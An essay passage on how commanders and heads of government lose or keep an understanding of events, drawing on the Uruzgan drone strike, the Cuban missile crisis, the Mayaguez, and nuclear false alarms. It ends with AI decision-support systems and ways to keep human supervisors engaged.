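If the observations are independent, the odds become 1 × 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, a probability of about 27%. The prayer convinced the pilot, but it doesn't change the odds, because devout people on both sides pray. The direction of travel matters most. But if the crew would have taken the vehicles for reinforcements had they driven towards the village, and for a flanking force had they driven away, the direction could not count against their theory. Without it the odds are 1.5, a probability of 60%. The crew mistook vehicles driving away for a flanking force, the reverse of Hooker's mistake, which was to take a flanking march for a retreat.

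McHale blamed the crew's conduct. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quotes him calling their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and reports his finding that they ignored or played down signs that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. Holder thinks the rules of engagement shaped what they looked for. To justify a strike, they had to find weapons, men of fighting age and movements that showed hostile intent, so they spent the night looking for those things instead of asking who else the passengers might be. The two explanations are compatible, but if Holder is right, a more professional crew might have made a similar mistake. He has only one case and admits he can't show how common the pattern is. He also wants stricter rules on weapons, but the crew's words in the transcript are damaging even without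 his interpretation.

The people involved in this strike had most of a night, whereas Captain Rogers of the *Vincennes* had less than five minutes, so lack of time does not explain their mistake. The video may even have made the strike more likely. The gunship's crew could not identify the vehicles as hostile, and without a drone the team might have settled for firing in front of the vehicles.

### What a distant headquarters can add

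McHale faulted the higher headquarters for contributing too little, although Abel and Singer would lead one to expect that meddling from above caused the disaster. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level. McHale found no breach of the rules of engagement but thought the strike went against the intention of McChrystal's directive of the previous year, which had told troops to do more to avoid killing civilians. An officer in a command post, who was not expecting an imminent attack and could ask a lawyer or an analyst for a second opinion, was better placed to notice this than the men near Khod.

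A distant headquarters may also know a crucial fact that people at the scene do not. Near Kandahar in April 2002, an American F-16 pilot saw gunfire below him and asked permission to shoot back. A controller in a radar aircraft told him to hold fire. Seconds later the pilot declared that he was acting in self-defence and dropped a bomb. The gunfire came from Canadian soldiers on a training exercise, and the bomb killed four of them. Someone higher up the chain of command already knew that friendly troops were there, but the warning reached the pilot just after the bomb hit.

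Clear cases in which a superior stepped in and prevented a mistake are harder to find. In 1975 President Gerald Ford let a Cambodian boat go after a pilot reported possible Western faces on board. The boat was carrying the captured crew of the American ship *Mayaguez*, though the pilots were stopping boats on Washington's orders in the first place. But the shortage of examples is weak evidence that such interventions are rare. If a colonel had called off the strike in Uruzgan, the three vehicles would have driven on and there would have been no inquiry or transcript.

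Political responsibility also gives a superior reason to involve himself. The general who watched the compound for two hours would have had to answer for any dead civilians, so it was reasonable for him to want to look. Abel himself would reserve a few decisions for the top, such as using weapons of mass destruction or being the first to use force against a country at peace. But responsibility doesn't give a general local knowledge, and he may do more good by asking the captain a question than by telling him where to put his men.

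A headquarters is not always more willing to face the facts, either. According to the Stars and Stripes article *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*, the special operations headquarters at first refused to report that the Uruzgan strike had probably killed civilians, although the drone's video showed women and children at the scene.

### Too much information and too little

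On the morning of 1 July 1916, almost any reliable news from beyond the British front trench would have helped Haig. When a commander has too little information, the obvious remedy is to get him more. He often knows what he is missing, although false reports can keep him from noticing, as they did with Haig.

Too much information is harder to notice than too little, because extra information tends to make people more confident whether or not it makes them more accurate. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, some of them clinical psychologists, a man's life history in four parts, and asked them the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him after each part. Between the first part and the last, their average accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, while their average estimate of their own accuracy rose from 33% to 53%. Reading a case history is not much like watching a convoy, but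 the drone's crew, who were wrong throughout, also seem to have become more confident as the night went on.

Too much information can also lead to a shortage of it, as van Creveld argued about Vietnam. An air force officer told Singer that he'd once had information that could have saved lives, but "it sat in someone's e-mail queue for six hours".

A fifth hour of video would probably not have helped in Uruzgan, since the crew would have interpreted it to fit their theory too. Someone needed to ask them what they would expect to see if the passengers were civilians. They would presumably have said no weapons, women and children in the group, and vehicles driving away from the fighting. The vehicles were already driving away, and the analysts in Florida had reported children.

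## Heads of government and high commands

The March 2026 white paper on NATO's Lessons Learned Portal claims that the highest echelons and policymakers lose touch with the situation most. The argument has three premises. Reports pass through more layers of summary on their way to the top, decisions there have greater consequences, and the people making them have less direct experience of what they are deciding about.

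The second premise is true but doesn't support the conclusion. Being able to start a nuclear war doesn't make a president worse informed than a lieutenant. His mistakes do more harm, so there is more reason to worry about whether he understands the situation, but that isn't evidence that he doesn't. Past crises can test the other two premises, provided the question is whether leaders understood less than their subordinates, not just whether they were wrong.

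### 27 October 1962

In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade on Cuba to stop the Soviet Union from bringing in more nuclear missiles. On October 27, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine, B-59, to make it surface. The American crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to ready the torpedo before Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped calm him. Other Soviet veterans dispute parts of Orlov's story, but not that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo.

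Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had explained the practice charges to Kennedy three days earlier, and Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signal, but the description apparently never reached the submarines. Kennedy therefore knew about the procedure but not about the danger. Nobody else on the American side knew about the danger either, including the sailors who dropped the charges from almost on top of the submarine, so layers of summary cannot explain why Kennedy didn't know.

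Kennedy also did not know about the nuclear warheads on land. Matthews (1998), in *The Political-Military Rivalry for Operational Control in U.S. Military Actions*, writes that the Soviets had 162 nuclear warheads in Cuba while the CIA was reporting none, and that 180,000 American troops were gathering for a possible invasion. The troops did not know about the warheads either.

The white paper's claim fits another event of that day much better. Charles Maultsby, an American U-2 pilot collecting air samples near the North Pole, strayed over Soviet territory because the northern lights hid the stars he was steering by. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to protect him. According to Michael Dobbs in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008), air force officers could follow his course from intercepted Soviet radar reports, but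 McNamara did not hear about it until more than an hour after Maultsby entered Soviet airspace.

Dobbs found a similar delay on 24 October, when Kennedy's advisers believed that Soviet ships were about to reach the blockade line. The most important ship, the *Kimovsk*, had turned round the day before and was hundreds of miles away.

### Why Kennedy kept such close control

Admiral George Anderson, the head of the navy, planned for his ships to order any vessel approaching the line to stop, then fire across its bow, then fire into its rudder. Kennedy wanted to be able to depart from this plan at any moment, perhaps by letting a ship through or by moving the line closer to Cuba to give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, more time to think. In the usual account, McNamara went to ask Anderson exactly what he would do at the first interception, and Anderson waved a book of naval regulations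 at him and told him to go back to his office. Anderson later said he couldn't remember putting it that way.

Matthews, a retired army colonel, thinks politicians should stay out of tactics, but he concludes that Kennedy was justified. Although Anderson knew far more about stopping ships, Kennedy better understood what stopping one might lead to, which is also part of comprehending the situation. It is hard to rank echelons by how well they understand a situation when each understands a different part of it.

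Kennedy's control may have prevented escalation, though this can't be tested. It was less complete than its admirers suggest, since it didn't extend to Maultsby's flight. It also included the practice depth charges. The best evidence that it helped comes from the 27th, when a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot. Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's permission, but when the news reached the White House that afternoon, Kennedy's advisers tended to see the attack as a deliberate escalation by Moscow. The American air force was ready to attack the missile site, and Kennedy told it to wait. He didn't know whether Moscow had ordered the attack, but waiting was a response he could accept either way.

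### Saigon and the *Mayaguez*

On the night of 29 April 1975, as North Vietnamese troops closed in on Saigon, helicopters carried Americans and Vietnamese from the US embassy to ships offshore. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger supervised the evacuation from the White House, and Matthews quotes an order in the president's name that allowed 19 more helicopters "and no more". Early the next morning, another presidential order limited the remaining flights to Americans. The evacuation team had promised places to about 420 people who were still waiting in the courtyard, and six more flights would have been enough for them.

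Embassy reports had kept putting the number of people waiting at 2,000 even as people left, so the White House may have thought that the crowd would never end. Kissinger later told an officer who had been in the courtyard that he first learned of the 420 from a television documentary in 1995. He had an obvious motive for preferring this explanation, and the last report Matthews mentions dates from the previous evening. Still, the case supports the first premise, because an officer in the courtyard could count the people waiting, while Washington had a number that somebody had stopped updating. Matthews argues that Kissinger should have left the decision to the men on the spot. Asking about the number might also have been enough, since it was odd for the queue to stay at 2,000 while hundreds of people left it.

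Less than two weeks later, Cambodian forces seized an American container ship, the *Mayaguez*, and removed its crew of 40. On the evening of 13 May, Washington time, American aircraft were trying to stop boats from moving between the island of Koh Tang and the mainland. According to the military's *After Action Report US Military Operations SS Mayaguez and Kaoh Tang Island*, a pilot sank one patrol boat eight minutes after President Gerald Ford gave permission to sink it.

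Then a pilot saw what looked like Caucasians huddled on the bow of another boat. General John Wickham at the Pentagon asked the White House by telephone for presidential approval to disable the boat, which might sink it (telephone transcript, Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1975). Brent Scowcroft, Ford's deputy national security adviser, replied, "Do you need it?" Less than an hour later, the National Security Council met and discussed boat by boat what the pilots should do (National Security Council minutes, Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1975). One speaker wanted the pilot to "destroy the boats and not send situation reports". Another asked what would happen if those boats also had Americans on them.

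The boat with the possible Caucasians aboard was carrying the crew. The pilots tried tear gas and warning shots on it but let it reach harbour. Ford gets some of the credit, since the minutes include an instruction not to attack that boat. But the historian Christopher Lamb, whose findings appear in the Department of War's *Lessons Learned From 1975 Mayaguez Incident*, gives most of it to Defense Secretary James Schlesinger. The Pentagon refused to issue orders to fire on all patrol vessels, fearing the crew might be on one, and Ford later dismissed Schlesinger for what he saw as insubordination.

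Marines then attacked Koh Tang, where officials wrongly believed the Cambodians were holding the crew. Ford, at least, seems to have known the crew might not be there. In his report to Congress, reproduced by the Reiss Center on Law and Security, he wrote that he had ordered the Marines to rescue such Americans "as might still be held there". The Cambodians released the crew as the attack was starting, and 41 American servicemen died in the battle and supporting air operations.

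Ford learned quickly that a destroyer had picked up the crew, and he ordered the Marines to disengage. But the first wave was barely holding on to the beach, and the second had not yet landed. Matthews thinks that carrying out the order would have been a disaster. Officers on the scene protested, and Lieutenant General John Burns, who commanded the operation, later said that he got the order to turn back the second wave overturned. Ford had the right facts about the crew but did not grasp what a daylight withdrawal would mean for men under fire.

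The Marines under fire also lacked information. American intelligence estimated that 100 to 200 fighters were defending the island, but the estimate did not reach the Marines properly, and they wrongly assumed they knew what their superiors knew. Commanders assumed their subordinates would arrange air support, but nobody did. *Abandon Ship* (Hughes, 2016) opens with another writer's charge that the president's office micromanaged the battle. Lamb's findings suggest that the Marines suffered at least as much from too little supervision.

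Everyone in the room also wanted the attack to show that the United States would still fight after losing Vietnam, and an assault on Koh Tang could show this wherever the crew was. Ford's decision therefore depended less on the crew's location than the attack's official purpose implied. Arendt similarly thought that concern for America's image had come to drive policy in Vietnam.

### The tree in Korea

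In August 1976, North Korean soldiers clubbed two American officers to death while a detachment was pruning a poplar that blocked the view between two checkpoints. General Richard Stilwell, the American head of the United Nations Command, planned to send a battalion-sized force to cut the tree down, and Washington approved the plan. Stilwell feared that the White House would give orders to units in the field and then cancel them, so he arranged for calls from above to go no further than his headquarters. Before the operation, the American ambassador tried to take the telephone from Stilwell's hand. Stilwell held on to it and said he would be happy to relay any questions the president had.

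Stilwell's chief of staff, John Singlaub, wrote in his memoirs that officials in Washington called repeatedly and that a signals colonel put them off each time with technical excuses. The colonel told Matthews that this was exaggerated and that he had taken no such calls himself. He said his deputy had taken one call from the White House and had offered to pass on questions and bring back answers, and the caller had not objected. A line for technicians also stayed open to the site, and communications staff in the Pentagon heard the chainsaw.

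The force cut down the tree and the North Koreans did not resist. This shows that a commander can keep Washington at a distance, but it is poor evidence that he needed to, because nobody knows what the White House would have said. Matthews admires Stilwell's nerve but thinks such tricks damage discipline in the long run. He prefers the open approach of Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who got the White House to agree beforehand in 1991 that its calls would go no further than Schwarzkopf's headquarters. Both arrangements let the president ask questions but made it harder for him to give orders directly to a company.

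Stories about meddling presidents generally need some care. Singlaub also claimed that Kissinger's voice came over the pilots' radios during the *Mayaguez* operation, but Matthews found that this never happened. Matthews also quotes the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow's story that Donald Rumsfeld steered a navy boat into Beirut by microphone. That story is apparently false too, since the officer in charge of communications that day says the best link he could set up reached only the fleet's flagship. Matthews, who sympathises with the soldiers, was surprised by how often the most colourful accounts had little basis. If those are the accounts people remember, high-level intervention will look more common and more foolish than it was.

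### Cohen's case for asking questions

In *Supreme Command* (2002), Eliot Cohen defends leaders who refuse to leave war to the generals. His four examples are Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion. Each held what Cohen calls an unequal dialogue with his officers, in which both sides spoke bluntly but the civilian had the last word.

In 1947 Ben-Gurion spent weeks questioning the leaders of the Haganah, the Jewish underground army in Palestine, about its weapons, training and organisation. Many of them expected to fight local irregulars. He concluded that the Haganah would soon face the regular armies of neighbouring states and was not ready. Its leaders had more recent military experience than he did, but in a different kind of war from the one he expected. This is a problem for the white paper's third premise, because direct experience helps only if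 the next situation resembles the last one.

Cohen thinks that Lyndon Johnson and McNamara asked their generals too few hard questions about how the ground war in Vietnam was supposed to be won. Johnson chose bombing targets himself, which many officers regard as the classic case of civilian interference, but a leader can spend hours every week on such details and still not know whether the strategy makes sense.

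Cohen's four leaders all won, so their biographies can't show that leaders who ask close questions do better on average than those who don't. Churchill pressed his commanders just as hard for a campaign in the Aegean islands in 1943, and it failed. Hitler questioned his generals in great detail and knew calibres and production figures, but by the end of the war he was still ordering attacks by divisions that barely existed. Cohen's argument is more persuasive about why questions help when they do. They can help only if the leader is willing to hear an answer that spoils his plan.

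A person without expertise can still ask a good question. During the *Mayaguez* crisis, Ford's photographer, David Kennerly, interrupted a meeting to ask whether the Cambodian government had ordered the ship's seizure or a local commander had acted alone. Ford writes in his memoirs that a stunned silence followed. He saw Kennerly's point and decided against bombing the mainland with B-52s.

### From missile warning to presidential order

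In most of these crises a leader could have taken another hour. Nuclear warning is different because a land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take fifteen minutes or less. If the president wants to launch American land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them, everything from detection to launch has to happen within that time. Published accounts, many of them based on the work of Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, suggest roughly the following.

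| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the heat of the rockets | 1 minute |
| A warning crew in Colorado judges whether the attack is real | 3 minutes |
| Officers find the president and assemble a conference call | 3 minutes |
| A senior officer describes the attack and the options | 1 minute |
| The president decides | Whatever is left |
| The president proves his identity with a code, and officers send the order | 2 minutes |
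| Launch crews fire the land-based missiles | 2 minutes |

The steps other than the president's own take about 12 minutes:

missile from Russia: 30 − 12 = 18 minutes to decide

missile from a nearby submarine: 15 − 12 = 3 minutes to decide

The first figure is generous, because finding the president may take longer and the missiles need time to get clear. Blair thought a president would have twelve minutes at most, and Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six.

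The warning system has failed badly at least twice. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD (the joint American and Canadian air defence command), at Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live system. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and, after about six minutes, were satisfied that there were no missiles.

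On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip in a communications device made warning screens show changing numbers of missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers again concluded that the alarm was false, because the numbers made no sense and NORAD's own sensors showed nothing. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, recounts in *From the Shadows* (1996) that during one such alarm, whose date is uncertain, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at night about 220 missiles, then another about 2,200. He was about to telephone President Jimmy Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a mistake.

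No one asked Carter to decide in either case. The people between him and the sensors protected him from a false report, although under the white paper's first premise such people are a source of distortion. They could do this because they had a second source that did not pass through the faulty computer.

### Decisions that procedure has already shaped

Suppose that the officers had been less careful and had called Carter. He would have had the undoubted legal authority to launch. But he could only have known what the officers told him, and a false alarm that had got past them would have sounded just like an attack:

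P(launch | attack) = P(launch | undetected false alarm)

The president's decision would not have depended on whether any missiles were coming. This is decoupling, even though he would have been awake, well advised and fully aware of the stakes.

Blair argued in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) that procedure also pushes the decision towards launching. By his account, American and Soviet forces had come to depend on launching before enemy warheads landed, because their command systems might not survive to send an order afterwards. Officers had rehearsed a short conference that moved from warning to a list of prepared options. The president, who had probably rehearsed very little, would join it near the end. General George Lee Butler, who commanded American nuclear forces in the early 1990s, later said that the system was built to drive a president towards launching under attack.

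Paul Bracken, in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), was more worried about the earlier stages of a crisis. Each side's sensors watch the other's forces. If one side puts its bombers on alert as a precaution, the other sees this and does the same, which seems to confirm the first side's fears. Bracken compared this to the mobilisations of 1914. The spiral can develop without any leader wanting it, and by the time one tries to stop it, hundreds of officers may be carrying out steps that each make sense alone. He saw central command mainly as a safety catch that keeps other triggers from firing.

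There are good replies to both of them. A president can decline to launch, because American submarines at sea would survive to retaliate later, so the deadline applies only to the land-based missiles. In 2013 Barack Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launching under attack. The procedures also worked in 1979 and 1980, in that the people following them found the errors. Since no president has ever faced the decision, Blair's evidence about how one would behave consists of training, equipment and the opinions of people like Butler. His argument about the pressure to launch is plausible, but it can't show that a president would give in to it.

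The effects of procedure are easier to show in the nuclear war plan itself, which presidents approve in outline and officers fill in. Fred Kaplan describes in *The Bomb* (2020) how Franklin Miller, a Pentagon civilian, reviewed the detailed plan around 1990 and found that it aimed nearly 700 weapons at Moscow and its surroundings. It seems unlikely that any president had wanted this. Planners had followed their rules in assigning weapons to one target after another, and nobody had asked what the total would do to the city. Miller had years to question the plan, rather than the minutes an alarm would allow, and his questions led to large cuts. A president probably has the best chance of gaining effective control over nuclear weapons long before any alarm.

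### What governments have done with AI

A decision-support system is software that selects, summarises or ranks information and options for a decision-maker. The best-documented case at the top of a military alliance is the version of the Maven Smart System that NATO bought in 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that would run a war in Europe. The procurement took only six months. Officials said the system would speed up decisions and bring scattered data together.

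NATO senior staff used the system against an invented enemy in an exercise called Steadfast Duel. JALLC, the alliance's lessons-learned centre, describes the 2025 edition as NATO's largest computer-assisted command-post exercise of the year and the first on collective defence to involve all 32 members. The system's use there doesn't show that commanders understood the situation better, but an exercise would be a good place to test this, since the organisers know exactly where the enemy is.

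Some leaders have said they use ordinary chatbots. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he quite often asked ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion, including whether his government should be thinking the complete opposite. After criticism, his spokesman said Kristersson did not give the chatbots sensitive information. That October, Major General William Taylor, then leading the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters he was using AI to help him think about how he made decisions. Neither man described a specific decision that a chatbot had changed. Kristersson's question is the kind Cohen would want a leader to ask, but he can't use a chatbot that has only public information to find out what his own officials have left out.

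Most of the detailed evidence about AI in war concerns officers far below this level, such as those who reportedly approved names from Lavender. There seems to be no public record of a head of government ordering or refusing a military operation because of an AI system's advice. Any such record might well be secret, so the lack of a public one is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened.

Much of the rest is prediction. In Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), an official asks which report a NATO commander should use if two member countries' AI models, trained on different national collections of images, contradict each other. Clausewitz would probably have worried more if both countries had bought the same model and their reports agreed, because the commander could mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

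In the first part of their two-part essay *Losing the Loop* (INSS, April 2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano argue more broadly that as AI moves from analysing information to proposing and directing action, it changes how fast people decide and at what point in the process, and so gradually reduces the human's role in the loop. In the second part, they add that even a system that only ranks options frames a leader's view before he begins to deliberate. They write that this has happened with intelligence and surveillance systems, but give no example. The essay gives their own views, not US policy. They accept that a human can stay meaningfully involved through "upstream design authority", which means setting a system's limits in advance. The plan for Moscow suggests that this works only if someone later checks how the system has applied those limits.

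AI could also remove layers of summary. If software lets a defence minister go straight from a one-line assessment to the drone video behind it, he no longer depends on five officers who each shortened the report. The first premise would then apply to him less than it did to Kissinger. But he would depend on a single program instead, and one of the officers might have mentioned that the number of people waiting hadn't changed all day.

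In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The month before, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, had said that AI would help leaders decide faster but would never decide for them. These promises protect formal control and are worth having, but they don't cover the software people use to find out what is happening. If the officers on duty on 9 November 1979 had believed their screens, which falsely showed a Soviet missile attack, and Carter had launched, a human would still have made the decision, but using false information.

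## Methods for keeping commanders informed

The officers who recognised the false alarm of November 1979 could check their screens against sensor data that had not passed through the same computer. Commanders have long checked reports from their own troops in a similar way, by sending a trusted observer to look at one chosen matter and report to them outside the regular chain of command. Van Creveld calls such an observer a directed telescope.

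### Napoleon's aides

Napoleon read the routine reports from his corps and sent an aide to check anything he doubted or could not find in them. Griffin quotes Napoleon's order to an aide, Lebrun, to visit the corps of one of his dukes and report on the duke himself, the infantry, artillery, transport, stores and hospitals, and "the rumors circulating in and around the corps". A duke had good reasons to leave some of this out of his own reports, especially rumours about himself. Another aide, General Bertrand, had to make sure that the guard could cross the river at Worms, and then judge whether a surprise attack could take the fortress of Hanau.

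An independent observer can correct biased reports because he gains nothing from the bias. Suppose that units claim 300 enemy dead at ten places. An observer visits two of them, chosen at random, where the units claimed 60 dead, and he finds 40:

reporting factor: 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5

estimated total: 300 ÷ 1.5 = 200

Two places are a small sample, and he would have to go back next month in case the factor had changed. But officers who know that somebody may come and count have less reason to exaggerate.

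Observers can also reduce the demand for reports, which van Creveld blamed for much of the trouble in Vietnam. In the American Civil War, General William Sherman used his aides heavily and required only one regular report from his subordinates, on troop strength. In the Second World War, General George Patton's staff visited the front every day, and Griffin writes that Patton's Third Army asked its units for fewer reports than any other field army in Europe.

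### Montgomery's liaison officers

Montgomery ran the best-known modern version while he commanded the 21st Army Group in 1944 and 1945. He kept six to eight liaison officers at his forward headquarters, all combat veterans and most of them majors. After a morning briefing they drove to different parts of the front, talked to the commanders there, and came back to tell him what they had found. He told one of them, the Canadian major Dick Malone, to find out exactly how far forward a unit's patrols were, how much ammunition it really had, how many casualties it had taken, and what its commander planned for the next day.

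Montgomery questioned these officers hard. Winston Churchill once listened to their reports for nearly two hours and called them "an invaluable cross-check" on the accounts from the various headquarters. A high proportion of the officers died doing this work.

The system did not prevent Montgomery's mistakes in Market Garden. A commander chooses where to point a directed telescope, so he is unlikely to point it at something he feels sure about.

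Griffin concludes that the value of such observers far outweighs their problems. He bases this mostly on famous commanders who used them and won, a weakness shared by Cohen's case for leaders who ask questions. He also repeats the doubtful story about the staff officer at Passchendaele as fact. His examples still support his narrower point about gaps in written reports.

### What observers cost

Marshal Joseph Joffre, who commanded the French armies early in the First World War, sent captains and majors to see whether his generals were carrying out their orders. Many generals lost their commands after bad reports from these officers. A general who feared dismissal might start managing what the officer saw as carefully as his own written reports, and he might hesitate to try anything that could look bad during a visit.

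In the Second World War, patrols from a British army regiment known as Phantom radioed news from the front straight to higher headquarters, usually within half an hour of the event. One American commander in Normandy greeted his Phantom officer with something like "What the hell are you doing here?" To calm such suspicions, Phantom's officers had to send facts without conclusions and name their source, usually the unit's commander or a member of his staff. In Patton's similar service, a senior member of the unit's own staff had to approve each message.

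These rules made the observers welcome, and some divisions later asked for them. But they took away much of the observers' independence. A message that a division's own staff has approved may arrive hours before the ordinary report and be just as biased. Observers could instead tell the local commander what they are going to report without asking his permission to send it. The commander could then correct mistakes, though he might still resent the report.

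General Dwight Eisenhower thought highly of these services but warned that one could become "a most objectionable thing" if it damaged relations between commanders. Observers can also be wrong, and Griffin notes that some commanders lost battles because they took an observer's word at face value.

The same method could work on a targeting program. An officer who did not help build the target list could take ten entries at random, go back to the original photographs and intercepts, and tell the commander directly how many he would have approved. The check would be slow, and he would need access to the original evidence, not just the program's summaries.

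### Giving the purpose and leaving the method

Mission command lets a commander manage with less information instead of supplying him with more. He states the purpose, provides the means and sets as few limits as he can. His subordinates tell him if the purpose no longer makes sense.

*Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) traces mission command from Moltke through the German army's interwar manual, which expected junior leaders to use their own judgement. American joint doctrine now calls for "decentralized execution based upon mission-type orders". British doctrine likewise calls for a style of command that does not depend on precise control and works amid uncertainty and disorder.

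If a division has twelve battalions and each faces five tactical decisions a day, the division faces 60 a day. If subordinates settle all but one in twenty, only three reach the divisional commander, few enough for him to understand each one. But he knows no more than before about the other 57, and he depends on his subordinates to recognise which three to send him.

In the American Civil War, General Robert E. Lee gave his generals simple orders, trusted them to act within his intent, and at first saw no need to send anyone to check. After the Seven Days' Battles of 1862, according to Griffin, he realised he had no way of knowing how his division commanders were operating during a fight. In March 1863 he asked the Confederate president for a corps of trained staff officers to make sure commanders obeyed orders.

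In June 1863, Robert E. Lee let his cavalry commander, J.E.B. Stuart, choose his own route north. Stuart rode around the Union army and was out of touch for about a week. The cavalry was Lee's main source of news about the enemy, so he had to learn from a spy that the Union army had crossed the Potomac River. By giving Stuart so much freedom, Lee lost his best means of finding out whether his own plan still made sense.

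In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) see unequal knowledge between levels as a pillar of mission command, while others see it as a limitation. Matei and Reed have a point, since a general and a captain need to know different things. They propose that AI should condense reports on their way up and turn them into concise guidance on the way down. That would save a great deal of reading but add another filter to the information each level receives.

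Mission command also requires superiors to accept mistakes they might have prevented, and it depends on subordinates who can be trusted to choose the method. It is poorly suited to some decisions, such as those in the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy could hardly have told Admiral Anderson to prevent a nuclear war and let him decide how.

### Boyd on orientation

People often justify automating command by saying that the side that decides faster wins. Many cite John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described decision making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop). In the popular version of his idea, a commander wins by completing the loop faster than his enemy.

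Boyd cared about speed, but he put orientation at the centre, meaning the picture of the world that a person forms by fitting together culture, past experience and new information. Orientation roughly corresponds to what Endsley calls comprehension, but it also affects what a person perceives. Boyd wrote that "orientation shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act". The drone crew over Uruzgan had already formed a picture of an enemy convoy, so they took what they saw next as further signs of one.

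Being faster therefore helps only if the orientation is good enough. In an invented contest, one commander makes twelve decisions in a day and gets 60% right, while another makes six and gets 90% right. If a wrong decision does as much harm as a right one does good, their scores are

fast: 7.2 − 4.8 = 2.4

slow: 5.4 − 0.6 = 4.8

The slower commander does twice as well. But if half of his decisions came too late to matter, he would score only 2.4 and lose his advantage. How much speed to give up depends on how quickly a decision loses its value, so Boyd's idea doesn't settle the question.

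In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, James Johnson (2022) uses Boyd's ideas to argue against automating command judgement. He says that machine learning finds patterns in past data, but wars seldom repeat themselves and enemies change the rules. There are hardly any data on nuclear war, so programmers would have to use simulations. People can draw on experience, guess at the best explanation and notice when the aim itself needs to change. Johnson concludes that military use of AI makes human involvement more important.

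Johnson also doubts that armies can safely confine AI to minor tactical jobs. A junior officer's choice can have political consequences, and an officer under pressure may treat a program's prediction as a judgement about what to do. He worries that junior leaders would have to assess the software, the ethics and the enemy all at once, and might change the software's settings in ways that conflict with their government's aims.

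Johnson accepts that the OODA loop is an analogy, and reports critics who find it vague, unoriginal and hard to test. Citing Boyd doesn't show that a machine would orient worse than a person. Johnson wrote in 2022, before staffs had the language models they now use, and his description of AI as narrow and trained on fixed data no longer fits all AI. People don't always cope well with novelty either, as Haig's first day on the Somme shows.

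The part of his argument about the commander depends least on the state of the technology. Even if a program interprets events better than the commander does, the commander needs his own understanding of them to notice that the program is working toward the wrong aim.

### Designing the machine around its supervisor

Engineers have suggested three main ways to help people who supervise automation. One is to leave them part of the work so that they keep thinking about it. At a headquarters, software might list possible targets and the objections to each. Officers would then choose among the targets and write down their reasons before seeing the software's ranking.

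Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment supports this, but the coloured-box game and the studies of professionals give it little support. An intermediate level can also make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

Making people decide first seems to reduce automation bias. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked people to choose healthier meal ingredients with advice from an AI. Some had to choose before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed bad advice less often than people who received an explanation with it, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. Commanders might well dislike software that made them wait, too.

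Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, expects AI to let staffs spend less time assembling information and more time working out what it means. Although this seems a better use of officers' time, they may learn to interpret a picture of the situation partly by assembling it, as Bainbridge's operators did in the half hour before their shift.

### Reasoning that a person can follow

Another suggestion, from Bainbridge, is that the computer should make decisions by methods, and at a speed, that a person can follow, even though these may not be the most efficient methods. An operator who disagrees with a decision needs to trace the computer's steps back to see where he stops agreeing, and he can't do that if it has processed a thousand factors in a second.

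She recommends this without an experiment to support it. Later experiments on showing people a machine's reasoning have had mixed results. Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people direct unmanned vehicles with a program that suggested plans. Participants made better choices when the program also displayed its reasons and uncertainty, and they took no longer. But in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right.

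An explanation probably helps when a person can check it against something else. An officer who is told "This building is a command post because three vehicles stop there every night" can look for the vehicles. A confidently worded explanation that he can't check may only make a wrong answer more persuasive. Bainbridge mentions a related precaution for control rooms, wiring the most important instruments directly to the plant and using computer displays for the detail. The operator can then still read those instruments if the computer is wrong.

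### Practice without the system

The third suggestion is regular practice without automation. Bainbridge would let operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or use a simulator if that is impossible. Operators can learn how a process generally behaves on a crude simulator, but they need a realistic one to train fast reactions. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so operators also need practice at solving unfamiliar problems.

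Stephen Casner and colleagues tested sixteen airline pilots in this way in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots still handled the controls well, even if they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. A headquarters should therefore practise judging targets and reserves without its software, since typing orders into a backup system would not exercise the skills most at risk.

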